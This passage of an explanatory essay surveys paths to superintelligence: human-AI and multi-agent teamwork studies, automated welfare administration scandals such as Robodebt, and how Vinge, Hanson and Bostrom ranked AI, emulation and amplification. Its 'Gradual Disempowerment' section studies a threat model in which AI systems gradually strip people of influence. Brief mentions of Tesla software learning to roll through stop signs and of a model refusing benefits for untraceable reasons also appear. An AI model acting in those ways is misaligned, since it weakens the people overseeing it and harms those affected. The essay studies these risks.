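So people usually did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Explaining the AI's advice to people, or showing them its confidence level, made no significant difference. The gain on creative tasks differed significantly from the loss on decisions, but with only 34 results, the gain itself could be due to chance.

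Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI are also better at judging when to ignore it. If so, a better AI can turn a good team into a bad one even if the people don't change. AI systems overtake people at more tasks every year, which moves those tasks from the +0.46 row to the −0.54 row.

However, in more than 95% of these systems a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance, and their small average gain wasn't statistically significant. The analysis also leaves out tasks that neither could do alone, which probably include many research projects. Anthropic's research teams, in which AI mainly assists, may well have synergy, even if the same people would make the AI less accurate at spotting fake reviews.

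More recent evidence on this is thin. Ciancarini and Pareschi mapped 84 groups of chess studies from 2023 to 2026 and found that human-AI teamwork had received comparatively little attention. They describe a 2025 experiment by Schut and colleagues, who extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four leading grandmasters. Afterwards, the grandmasters were better at solving problems on their own. The experiment shows that people can learn from a superhuman machine, but not that they could add anything to its play.

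### When do more AI agents help?

A network could also consist entirely of AI agents. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report. A coordinating agent asks one agent to find news and company filings, another to extract the figures, and a third to write code that analyses the trends. It then combines their results. Such agents can exchange information much faster than human staff, and if they are copies of one model, their aims are less likely to conflict.

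Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested whether this kind of teamwork helps. They compared single agents with four forms of team, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, for 260 combinations in total. In the first form, the agents worked separately and a program combined their answers. In the other three, they had a coordinator, debated with each other, or did both. Teams and single agents had the same tools and the same total computing budget.

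| Task | Success of one agent | Best form of team | Worst form of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | about 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 35% | about 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | about 56% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

In relative terms, the results range from an 81% improvement to a 70% decline, with an average change of −0.3%. Several agents can investigate different parts of a financial analysis at once, but each step in making an object in Minecraft depends on the one before. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the object. A team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, even though every agent could already see the inventory, and used up its budget on messages.

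Using a team of agents usually stopped helping once a single agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks. On the two programming benchmarks, this rule held for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The models in the experiment are about a year old. Newer ones may cooperate better, but they also do more by themselves, which leaves less for a team to add.

Conversation was the main source of overhead. Kim and colleagues found that the total number of turns (rounds of thinking and replying) grew roughly as the size of the team to the power 1.724. At that rate, doubling a large team takes about 3.3 times as many turns. Even if useful work grew in proportion to team size, doubling the number of turns would increase output by only about 50%. A network that grew only by adding members in this way would have sharply diminishing returns.

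That curve comes from very small teams and shouldn't be applied to thousands of agents, because large organisations don't have everyone talk to everyone. A thousand agents form 499,500 possible pairs, but they need only 999 links if each agent below the top reports to one superior. The fixed budget makes the experiment a fair test of organisation, but a company with spare chips would want to know whether ten agents with ten times the computing power can beat one, which the experiment didn't test.

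*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) also finds an optimum at a modest team size. Agents building software applications together each used the least text in teams of about eight, though this doesn't measure the quality of the finished software. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) compares such limits with those of firms, where growth helps up to a certain size and then hurts. Firms have found ways to raise that limit, and groups of agents might too.

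### A separate path, or the form the AI path takes?

Evans and colleagues think the next intelligence explosion will be social. They call the usual picture of a single self-improving mind "almost certainly wrong", because earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of combining minds, such as language and writing. They expect intelligence to grow "like a city", with billions of people and hundreds of billions of agents working together in constantly changing teams. An agent with a hard problem could copy itself, divide the work among the copies and merge their results, and each copy could do the same.

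Part of their evidence comes from single models. Models that write out their reasoning before they answer, such as DeepSeek-R1, often produce a debate between several points of view. When researchers strengthened these debates, the models did better on hard problems. This suggests that argument helps reasoning, but it doesn't show that a network is necessary, because each debate took place within one model. It may also explain why teams add less as single agents improve, since a good enough model may already do much of the arguing itself.

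Evans and colleagues also write that the intelligence explosion "is already here", by which they mean that larger social units of thought are emerging. That isn't an explosion in Good's sense, and the fact that people and agents work together doesn't show that each improvement makes the next one come sooner.

Tomašev and colleagues argue, more cautiously, that general intelligence might first appear as a "patchwork" of narrower agents that hire one another. The most capable models are too expensive for most jobs, so businesses will use cheaper specialists, and shared communication standards let those specialists find each other. The change could be sudden if someone introduced a much better coordinator. People might fill the remaining gaps, such as physical work.

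Their case was stronger when single models were more uneven in ability. They wrote that most models could manage software tasks only up to about three hours long. As models become more general, a patchwork is less likely to reach general intelligence first. But the argument from cost still holds, because it would be wasteful to sort mail with a model that could do everything.

A network of agents is still part of the AI path. Eth and Davidson count the programs that organise a model's work as AI software, so a better coordinator is a software improvement. The agents also need the same chips and underlying models as other AI systems. In Kim and colleagues' statistical analysis, more capable models performed better, while the number of agents had no clear effect by itself. If AI research speeds itself up, thousands of cooperating agents will probably do the work, and how well they cooperate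 will affect how much progress they make.

A network that includes people is more plausibly a separate path from AI, but only while it needs them. If it always needs them, its growth eventually depends on a few billion people who think at a fixed speed, just as growth depends on labour in economic models where machines can't replace workers. Any growth after it stops needing them comes from AI. Mixed teams could still speed up research a great deal in the meantime, especially since only a small share of humanity does research now. They could also matter for a long time if AI stalled, but a singularity would then require better tools and organisation to keep making the same people more productive, with each gain larger or quicker than the last.

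## Will rule-following automated systems reshape society before any superintelligence?

The networks of humans and machines that most people deal with are tax offices, benefit agencies and banks. In some of these, software now decides most cases without human review. Several writers think this automation deserves more attention than superintelligence, but their claims about it differ widely.

### Already, for longer, or instead?

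The most modest claim is that automated administration already governs people's lives. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher worried that algocracy, or rule by algorithm, could lack legitimacy. If nobody can follow how a system reaches its decisions, citizens can't take part in them or properly challenge them, even when the results are good.

Others claim that automated administration will matter more than superintelligence for some time. In *Nexus* (2024), the historian Yuval Noah Harari warns more about AI bureaucrats that decide who gets a loan or a job than about rebellious robots. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a reason this period might last decades. They compare AI with electricity, which took a long time to change factories because owners had to reorganise the work around it, and they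 expect people to adopt AI most slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

Erik J. Larson, a critic of AI forecasts, argues in Mind Matters' *The Modern World's Bureaucracy Problem* that we will get bureaucracy instead of a singularity. He describes what happened after someone broke into his credit card account and replaced his bank details with false ones. To verify his identity, the company asked for the account number on file, which was now the false one. He failed the check because he didn't know it, and the agent asked whether he would like to make a payment. Larson thinks that any singularity will be like this on a larger scale, with so many forms and procedures that nobody knows what is going on. He relies on anthropologist David Graeber's "Iron Law of Liberalism", which holds that every attempt to cut red tape ends up increasing the rules, the paperwork and the number of officials.

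Larson's story shows that rules can defeat their own purpose, but a society could be overwhelmed by paperwork and still build a superintelligence. The Iron Law is also doubtful. Hughes (2018), in *Algorithms and Posthuman Governance*, reported that public employment had fallen throughout the industrialised world, partly because of computers. In the United States, federal civilian staff had fallen from 4.3% of the population in the 1960s to 2%. Paperwork may still have grown, since software can produce forms much faster than clerks.

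We can test the claim about the present by looking at what automated agencies do now. Whether they will matter more than superintelligence for some time also depends on when superintelligence arrives. The claim that they will reshape society instead of superintelligence requires a reason to think superintelligence will never arrive.

### From the counter to the code

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) explains how power shifts when an agency automates. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials meet citizens and have a lot of discretion to decide how a general rule applies to a particular person.

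Officials at the Dutch student grants office used to know many of the students and sometimes phoned to ask how they were doing. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education.

Computers came in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. Printing standard letters required standard decisions, which in turn required standard information, so each automated step forced the office to standardise the one before. By the early 1980s, officials mostly pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal, an arrangement Bovens and Zouridis call a screen-level bureaucracy. After a new law in 1986, clerks only typed in the forms, and a person assessed an application only if the student objected. Later, students began to enter their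 own data, and the computer could get income figures from the tax authority, so the typing jobs were disappearing too. This made the office a system-level bureaucracy, in which software decides individual cases.

Speeding fines in the Netherlands changed faster. Before 1990, a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a traffic sign had been missing. Under the system introduced that year, a camera photographs the number plate, a central agency's computer sends the fine, and a missing sign no longer reduces it. At first, the penalty notice didn't include the agency's telephone number.

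| | Street level | Screen level | System level |
|---|---|---|---|
| What computers do | Store data | Assess cases | Decide cases and communicate the result |
| Human part in individual cases | Full | Partial | None, unless someone objects |
| Most important staff | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
| Discretion of officials who apply the law | Ample | Little | None |

The people who turn the law into code still have to use discretion. Suppose that students who live with their parents get a smaller grant, and one student sleeps at home three nights a week. An official could ask her about it, but a designer has to choose a cut-off in advance for every student in the country. In the real grants system, the designers put one reading of the travel expense rules into the software, and an administrative court later rejected that reading.

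Bovens and Zouridis see benefits in this arrangement. The software doesn't take into account whether someone came by car, and they cite research that found that decisions made with full support from expert systems were of better legal quality. The method suits laws with an if/then form and agencies with thousands of similar cases, but it suits teaching and nursing much less well. In a follow-up chapter, Zouridis, Bovens and a colleague (2020) extended the idea to organisations that use data science to decide where to intervene.

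### How Robodebt invented debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, shows how much damage one design choice can do. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces the official inquiry's account of the scheme. Officials had long compared benefit records with tax records. Before Robodebt, when the two didn't match, a compliance officer reviewed the file and could phone the person or ask the employer for details. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year. Robodebt replaced most of that work with five steps.

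1. Software compared the earnings that employers had reported to the tax office with those that the benefit recipient had declared.
2. If the figures differed, the department told the recipient to go online and explain.
3. If the recipient didn't reply, couldn't explain the difference or simply confirmed the employer's total, the software divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given. This was often the whole financial year.
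4. The software worked out what benefit the recipient would have qualified for in each fortnight on that averaged income, and treated any excess as a debt.
5. The department recovered the money from current benefits or tax refunds, or sent debt collectors. It could also add a 10% penalty.

An example with invented benefit rules, simpler than the real ones, shows what goes wrong. A woman works full-time from July to December and earns A$2,000 a fortnight. In January she stops work to study, and until June she receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. She correctly reports that she earns nothing while she studies, so she owes nothing. Her employer has reported only that it paid her A$26,000 that financial year, which in Australia starts in July.

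| Per fortnight | July–December | January–June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | none | A$500 |
| Benefit allowed on averaged earnings | not applicable | A$50 |
| Supposed overpayment | none | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights, the supposed debt comes to A$5,850, or A$6,435 with the penalty. In general, if $B(e)$ is the benefit payable on earnings $e$, the invented debt is

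$$\sum_t \left[ B(e_t) - B(\bar{e}) \right]$$

where $e_t$ is what the person really earned in fortnight $t$, $\bar{e}$ is the average, and the sum covers the fortnights on benefits. People usually claim benefits when they are earning least, so the average tends to be higher than their real earnings in just those fortnights.

The example follows the case of Deanna Amato, who had worked full-time for half a year before she began to study. Her 2019 test case made the government admit the scheme was unlawful. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the data for the Royal Commission, wrote in The Conversation that very few people with earnings had a stable income across the year: under 3% of those on youth payments, around 5% of those on the main unemployment and student payments, and 5–10% of those on parenting payments. The software's assumption of a stable income was therefore false for at least nine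 in ten of them.

From September 2016, the department sent out 20,000 notifications a week, as many as its officers had previously reviewed in a year. An earlier pilot had shown that only about 40% of people made contact, so the designers could have predicted that averaging would become the normal method. By late January 2017, according to its figures, the department had raised debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those the online system had dealt with. These people had to prove what they had earned up to five years before, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. The debt notices didn't explain the calculation, and the designers had deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online.

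None of this required advanced AI, since the flawed step was averaging income, which takes only simple division. It wasn't an innocent programming error either, because government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which based benefits on actual fortnightly income. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 didn't mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official intentionally misled another department during the preparation of that proposal, and that a second intentionally misled the Ombudsman, an independent watchdog, in 2017. The Ombudsman concluded that the system complied with the law, and it ran for another two years. The Commission didn't refer either official to prosecutors, because their key admissions were not admissible in a criminal trial.

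Robodebt fits what Bovens and Zouridis expected. The few people who designed it applied their misreading of the law to everyone the system covered. A compliance officer who made the same mistake would have harmed only the people in his own files, and his colleagues might have noticed.

### Michigan and the Netherlands

*Accountability and justice* reports that Robodebt raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. Two other scandals hurt fewer people but show that the problem isn't limited to Australia.

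In October 2013, the US state of Michigan introduced MiDAS, a system to detect fraud in unemployment benefit claims. It sent people a questionnaire and could find them guilty of fraud if they didn't answer in time, with penalties of up to four times the disputed amount. Claimants who later sued said the software spread a quarter's earnings evenly over the weeks, which is nearly the same arithmetic Robodebt used. When the state reviewed about 22,000 findings that the computer had made alone, 93% were wrong. Findings that also involved an employee held up better, although the state reversed many of those too.

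Software had a smaller part in the Dutch childcare benefits affair. The tax authority used a risk model to choose which claims to examine, and one of its inputs was whether the parent had Dutch nationality. Officials then read the law so strictly that a family that received €10,000 and couldn't document a few hundred euros of its own contribution might have to repay all of it. People made and defended that rule, and the highest administrative court upheld it until 2019. The affair brought down the Dutch government in January 2021.

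| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software did | Calculated debts | Found people guilty of fraud | Selected people for investigation |
| People affected | About 433,000 | About 40,000 | About 26,000 parents in early estimates, more since |
| Error rate | No overall figure | 93% of the computer-only findings reviewed | No overall figure |
| Redress | A$751 million in debts repaid, plus A$587 million | About $21 million refunded, plus $20 million | At least €30,000 for each recognised victim |

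Michigan's 93% is the only real error rate in the table, so it can't be compared with the other figures. Redress differs even more. Compensation beyond repaid debts averages about A$1,400 per affected person for Robodebt and $500 for MiDAS, against a minimum of €30,000 in the Netherlands. In practice, fewer people share the money. About 125,000 people registered for the latest Robodebt settlement, according to The New Daily (2026), which puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The original budget package was supposed to save A$1.7 billion.

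The victims have also had to wait. The Federal Court approved that settlement in June 2026, and Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says payments to people who want an individual assessment should start in mid-2028, thirteen years after the scheme began.

Together these cases are strong evidence that automated administration already governs the lives of at least those people who depend on the state. They don't show that it has reshaped society as much as a singularity would. Robodebt's victims made up less than 2% of Australians, and the country kept the means to stop the scheme, though it was slow to use them.

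### Did the singularity happen two centuries ago?

If an office full of rules can have such power without being intelligent, the age of inhuman systems may have begun long before computers. The statistician Cosma Shalizi has argued that the true singularity started about two hundred years ago, with the self-regulating market and modern bureaucracy. The political scientist Henry Farrell, his co-author on a later article, sets out the argument in *Shoggoths amongst us* (Farrell, 2023).

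On this view, markets and bureaucracies are machines for processing information on a scale no mind can handle. A battery maker doesn't need to know how miners extract lithium, because the price sums up the information it needs. A tax office reduces each citizen's complicated life to a few categories that officials can compare. People depend on these systems but can't fully understand them. Shalizi says they have "an implacable drive" to expand, although they have no purposes like ours.

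The science-fiction writer Charles Stross similarly called corporations very old, very slow AIs in a 2017 talk. In *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies*, the economist Brad DeLong adds ideologies and professions to the list of "slow-AI" systems.

Whether this puts the singularity in the past depends on how you define it. The industrial revolution fits the accelerating-change sense, and it left people in a world their ancestors could hardly have predicted. But it didn't produce a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, which excludes companies, and Farrell says that markets and bureaucracies aren't intelligent. There was no intelligence explosion either, because people redesigned these institutions at the speed of human thought and politics.

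Farrell concludes that we can stop worrying about a future singularity and study how language models will change the older systems they resemble. His research programme is sensible, but it doesn't follow that nothing larger is coming, since industry transformed human life after farming already had.

DeLong points out a more important difference, which is that the new systems are fast and adaptive and might become autonomous, while the old ones run on people. A ministry needs clerks and a market needs buyers, sellers and workers, and all of them can refuse, strike, leak documents or vote. If AI replaces those people, the institution may keep working with no one inside it who could object.

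### Losing influence without a leap

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, develops this idea into an argument about catastrophe. It starts by explaining why economies and governments serve human interests as well as they do. One reason is explicit control, such as voting and consumer choice. Another is that companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so they can't neglect people too badly.

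AI could remove institutions' dependence on people one sensible decision at a time. A company replaces some staff with AI because its competitors have. Wages become a smaller part of the economy, and the government gets more of its revenue from firms that run AI and less from workers. It then has more reason to please those firms and less reason to pay for schools. People who want to resist have less money and can't threaten to stop work. AI systems also write more of what people read, so culture depends less on human approval. Each change makes the others easier, and no AI has to rebel or suddenly become much more intelligent.

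The decline in military staffing is at least consistent with this story. Hughes noted that the US military had shrunk from 3 million active personnel in the 1950s to 1.4 million, and that the army expected robots to replace a quarter of combat soldiers by 2030. Yet smaller armies haven't so far made rich democracies noticeably less responsive to voters. Pensioners do little paid work but still have a lot of political power, because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues would presumably answer that pensioners live in a society where other people still work and fight.

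The argument depends on whether rights and votes can survive for long when almost nobody has economic or military importance. History gives little guidance, because no state has ever been able to do without most of its people. The outcome also depends on who gains the influence that ordinary people lose. If a small group of owners or officials directs the AI systems, the result is an oligarchy, unless competition forces even that group to follow the systems' advice, in which case nobody is in charge.

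Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, warn that governments with powerful AI could watch and control their citizens as never before, or that private groups with powerful AI could make governments irrelevant. Free societies have to stay in the narrow corridor between these two outcomes.

Gradual disempowerment requires far more capable AI than Robodebt did, because the systems have to do most human work. This makes it a slow version of the AI path and a poor example of rule-following bureaucracy. But even without an intelligence explosion, it could leave people unable to steer events, much as in Sandberg's linear takeover.

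### When the official can use judgement

Language models weaken the case for expecting a future run by rigid rules. A good one handling Amato's case could have read her payslips, noticed that she stopped work when her course began, and asked about it. Bullock and colleagues expect advanced AI to produce "artificial bureaucrats" that use judgement in complicated tasks. An AI agent doing a policy analyst's job might have one copy of itself read the licensing rules, another check the case law and a third contact outside parties, then combine the results for a human to approve.

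Even so, authorities may prefer rules. Bullock and colleagues describe how Tesla's driving software, trained on human drivers, learned to roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. Police often tolerate this in people, but a regulator could now see every rolling stop. In 2022, Tesla had to recall the software and make it stricter than most human drivers.

Judgement also makes mistakes harder to trace. Once Robodebt's critics knew about the averaging, anyone could check the calculation. A language model might refuse a benefit for reasons that its makers couldn't reliably identify, even by asking it. Farrell notes that people can, at least in principle, follow the paper trail of an ordinary bureaucratic decision, which is much harder with a model trained on an enormous body of text.

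In *Engineered Autopoiesis*, Markou (2026) argues that people still exercise discretion here too, when they choose training data, set thresholds and handle exceptions. He is criticizing a different kind of singularity, which Abdi Aidid and Benjamin Alarie describe in *The Legal Singularity* (2023). They imagine a legal system so complete that practically any legal question would have an instant and just answer. They report predicting outcomes in one kind of tax case with over 90% accuracy. At 90% accuracy, an agency with 100,000 cases would still get 10,000 wrong answers.

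Markou also objects that prediction from old cases can't do everything a court does. A new judgment can overturn a precedent for everyone, but one new case added to 10,000 old ones will barely change a statistical model. This is a problem for systems that only extrapolate from past decisions. A language model with the new judgment in its instructions could apply it the same day, though someone would have to check that it did.

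Human officials make mistakes too, as some of the stories about sewing and cars show. Hughes cites a study in which automated selection was 50% more accurate than people at choosing the best job candidates. He concedes that sentencing software has been less successful at reducing bias, because its data come from a racist society.

Australia also averaged incomes unlawfully outside Robodebt. Services Australia's *Information about income apportionment* describes a separate practice, common before December 2020, of dividing someone's earnings evenly over two or more benefit fortnights when a payslip didn't show the days worked. Parliament of Australia's *Miscalculation* explains that the agency used this method where the law didn't permit it. A conscientious official who followed the method would have repeated the mistake in every such case. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*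 quotes the Royal Commission's report as calling the removal of people "a key factor in the harm" of Robodebt. That seems right about the speed and scale, but people can also apply an unlawful rule.

The average error rate can therefore mislead. Suppose 100 officials each decide 1,000 cases and get 5% wrong, while software decides the same 100,000 cases and gets 3% wrong. The software makes 3,000 mistakes instead of 5,000. However, the officials' mistakes vary, so an applicant failed by one official might do better with another, whereas the software may fail the same kind of person every time. But once somebody finds a fault in the software, one correction can fix every future case. The Australian government was able to cancel all the averaged debts together because they had a common cause. The harm such a system does depends heavily on how soon someone with the power to stop it finds out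 about the fault.

### Who checks the decision in 2026?

For years, the European Union's data protection law has given people a right, with exceptions, not to face a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. In 2020, a Dutch court stopped SyRI, a government system that combined databases to look for welfare fraud. In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled in the Schufa case that a credit score can count as an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily.

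The Schufa ruling closes a loophole in which an agency has one person at the end of the process approve whatever the computer produces. The Dutch grant officials of the early 1980s had that job. A human check does little unless the person has the time, information and authority to reach a different answer.

Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including a consistent legal framework for automated government services and a body to audit them. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the government has carried out those on the budget process and on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman. From 10 December 2026, Australian privacy law requires organisations to disclose in their privacy policies which kinds of significant decisions they leave to computer programs. These disclosures would help campaigners more than people who have just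 received a debt notice. In the United States, a White House memorandum of April 2025 gave federal agencies a year to adopt minimum safeguards for high-impact AI, including testing before use, human oversight and a way to appeal.

Most of these rules address single decisions by identifiable systems. They would be harder to apply to AI agents that plan a task, consult each other and act over several days. Bullock and colleagues examined the US government's 2023 inventory of over 1,000 uses of AI and found mostly tools that processed data, made predictions or supported human decisions, and no agents that completed varied and complex tasks by themselves. They cite a principle from earlier research that AI should decide alone only in clear, repeatable and fairly simple cases, though Robodebt's designers probably thought their cases met that standard.

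### How long is "before"?

Some evidence from government supports Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation of slow adoption. Bullock and colleagues describe a field evaluation in which a model identified fraudulent firms, and inspectors confirmed that the firms didn't exist. But the tax department acted on the warnings late and inconsistently because nobody had set up a process for following them up, which better software wouldn't have fixed.

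Governments can move quickly when automation promises savings. A Cabinet committee approved Robodebt only six weeks after the first ministerial briefing on it in February 2015. The government did not admit that the scheme was unlawful until more than four years later.

That delay matters more if AI is speeding up, as METR's finding of a doubled pace at Anthropic suggests. If systems that surpass people at nearly everything arrived in 2032, automated administration would still have come first, but it would have mattered more for only about as long as Robodebt's victims have waited for compensation. If superintelligence took until 2080, several generations would live under automated offices, and the design of those offices might affect more lives than any laboratory did. So the claim that bureaucracy will matter more "for some time" depends on AI progress being slow, and these scandals give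 no reason to expect that progress to stop.

Automated administration could also make a later superintelligence more powerful. An agency that already issues decisions without involving any official would only need to install new software to give an AI authority over those decisions, while an agency whose staff decide every case would first have to persuade or replace thousands of people.

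## How have the paths been ranked, and how have the rankings held up?

The path that comes first determines how long people live with automated offices before something more powerful arrives. Vinge, Hanson and Bostrom each argued for an order for the paths, and events have since supported some of their premises and undermined others.

### Vinge: build on the brain

In 1993, Vinge thought that intelligence amplification was very likely "a much easier road" to superhumanity than pure AI. He argued that the hardest problems are already solved in the human brain, so building on it should be easier than finding out "what we really are" and then building a machine that is all of that. As a possible precedent, he cited Cairns-Smith's speculation that biological life began as an add-on to a more primitive kind of life that grew like crystals.

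Brains do contain those solutions, but connecting anything to a brain has proved very hard, and no implant has yet made a healthy person think better. The premise that building AI would require first working out what people are was wrong. Developers built today's language models without working that out. They trained large networks on enormous amounts of text, and they still only partly understand how the models work.

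The more modest kinds of amplification on Vinge's list did much better. He wanted interfaces that would free people from sitting in front of a computer, and he expected obvious commercial demand to produce them. Billions of people now carry devices that do this, but the devices haven't given them superhuman intelligence.

Vinge's emphasis moved towards AI. *Non-Singularity scenarios*, Brand's summary of a talk Vinge gave in February 2007, says Vinge expected AIs to drive the transformation and to pass human ability "with shocking suddenness" once they could educate themselves. Vinge's notes for the talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), say only that we may "create (or become)" creatures that surpass us, so part of the shift may be Brand's wording. A year later Vinge still expected a combination of paths, but by 2010 he had dropped biology from his list.

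### Hanson: copy what you can't design

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compared emulation to porting software. A programmer can move a program to a new kind of computer without knowing how it works, as long as she understands the language it is written in. Similarly, someone could copy a brain by learning how each small unit responds to its neighbours. Designing a mind from scratch might be one of the hardest tasks people ever attempt. If so, Hanson argued, emulation could arrive first, because computers could match the brain's power long before anyone knew how to program them with human intelligence.

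This argument holds only if computing power comes early, AI design takes a long time, and brain scans and neuron models are ready before the design problem is solved. The first condition looks sound, since a lack of data now limits emulation more than a lack of computing power does. The other two look much weaker. Nobody has scanned a whole mammalian brain in the necessary detail, and AI design may not require the understanding that Hanson assumed. He compared writing a mind, which requires understanding how minds work, with copying one that nobody understands. He left out machine learning, which lets developers train a system without fully understanding it, so emulation has lost its main advantage.

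Hanson kept his ranking for a long time. His blog post *Researcher Returns Diminish* estimates that emulations will arrive within roughly a century and argues that AI built by the usual methods should take centuries at past rates of progress. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, written when GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were making news, he gave a median date of about 2150 for human-level AI. By then he thought emulation was only "a bit more likely" than AI built on language models to reach that level first.

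He had a personal reason for caution. In 1983, impressive demonstrations persuaded him that human-level AI was near, so he left graduate school and spent nine years on AI research. He concluded that such demonstrations appear every decade and that people are bad at judging how far away human-level AI is. This is a good reason to distrust any single demonstration. But someone who discounts all of them will also miss one that does show human-level AI is near, so at some point we have to look at what the systems can do.

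Hanson also argued that emulations would matter even if other AI already did most of the work. In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, he pointed out that people still walk although they have cars, and that old technologies survive where needs vary a lot. Emulations would run on the same hardware as other software, so they could stay competitive at some jobs for a long time. He first gave at least a 5% chance that his emulation scenario would be a useful guide to the future, and later gave 80%.

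That estimate assumes that AI improves gradually, through many separate advances. Hanson called the alternative, in which one team suddenly invents a system that does nearly everything better, "pretty crazy". So far he has been right, since progress has come through a long series of models from competing companies. But AI that improves gradually can still eventually do almost every job. If that happens before anyone can copy a brain, there will be little work left for emulations.

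### Bostrom: machines overtake biology

In a 2014 article for The Conversation, Bostrom claimed more modestly that several paths should eventually lead to human-level machine intelligence, and that we don't know which will get there first. He was confident only that enhanced people would not keep up with machines. He argued that the limits of information processing are far higher in machines than in any cortex, and that cleverer people would speed up computer science and so bring the machines sooner.

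A technology with higher limits can still arrive later, so the point about limits doesn't settle the order. The point about computer science is more relevant, but nobody can test it until there are enhanced scientists. Bostrom's ranking has held up so far largely because children take twenty years to grow up. Embryo selection offers a few IQ points at best, while METR found that the pace of AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in a year.

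His expectation that emulation research would also lead to brain-inspired AI has held up less well. Today's neural networks are based partly on early ideas about neurons, but they didn't come from an attempt to copy a brain.

Bostrom also ranked the paths by how desirable they were, as distinct from how likely. He most favored enhancing people first, so that more competent people would oversee the arrival of machine intelligence. Among the machine paths, he preferred mathematics to brain-inspired design or brute computing power, because it would force developers to understand what they were building. Machine learning with huge amounts of computing power is closer to the paths he liked least. Vinge had also hoped that amplification would be safer than AI, but he later worried that enhanced individuals would form "a rather sinister elite".

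### What experts said about routes

Surveys usually ask when human-level AI will arrive, but very rarely how. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011) asked both questions at a conference their Oxford institute held in January 2011. They collected 35 forms, a response rate of about 41%. Of the 32 people who answered a question about what the first human-level machine intelligence would be, 8 expected a brain emulation, 12 a machine substantially inspired by biology, and 12 a completely artificial one.

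Sandberg and Bostrom couldn't distinguish this result from an even split. If the three answers were equally popular, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 60% of the time. They also warned that the sample was small and self-selected, and that some participants had come in groups and probably shared opinions.

Respondents to the same poll were asked to name a milestone after which they would expect human-level machine intelligence within five years. At least seven of the 24 answers involved emulating an animal, such as a dog or a monkey, which nobody has come close to doing. Another respondent named an AI that could do AI research at a human level, which now looks much nearer than animal emulation.

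Müller and Bostrom surveyed a larger group in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They invited 549 people and received 170 replies. They asked which approaches might contribute most to a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. People could choose any number of 17 options. These are the ten most popular, plus the option that nothing would work.

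| Option | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 48% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42% |
| Algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience | 42% |
| Artificial neural networks | 40% |
| Faster computing hardware | 37% |
| Large-scale datasets | 36% |
| Embodied systems | 35% |
| Methods that nobody yet knows | 33% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29% |
| Evolutionary algorithms or systems | 29% |
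| No method will ever contribute | 18% |

Neural networks, fast hardware and large datasets, the main ingredients of today's leading systems, came fourth, fifth and sixth. Fewer than half of the respondents chose any one of them. Those ingredients began to produce capable language models only about five years later, so even people close to the field had a poor sense of which approach would advance fastest. Sandberg's *What if we succeed*, a set of slides for a 2013 AI conference, notes that experts and amateurs are about equally good at predicting AI, and that fields driven by new ideas are inherently unpredictable. It describes emulation as a tortoise and AI as a hare, presumably because scanning improves steadily while AI can advance quickly or stall.

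Support for emulation, 29% overall, varied widely between the groups surveyed. Müller and Bostrom drew their sample from four groups: a conference on the philosophy of AI, two conferences in Oxford on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a Greek AI association, and the hundred most-cited AI authors. In the AGI group, 46% chose emulation, while none of the most-cited authors did. The AGI group supplied 72 of the 170 replies and about two-thirds of the votes for emulation. Without it, the overall figure would be about 16%.

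### Whose opinions do these surveys measure?

Respondents probably favour routes they know. According to the raw results on the PT-AI conference website, 107 of the 170 respondents came from computer science and only 3 from biology, physiology or neuroscience. An AI researcher sees progress in AI every week but may not know what a new microscope can do. People who think AI can't succeed are also less likely to make a career of it.

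Bias can favour emulation too. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote the 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, and their institute hosted the 2011 conference and the AGI meetings where the idea was popular. Many attendees had presumably heard the case for emulation from its strongest supporters.

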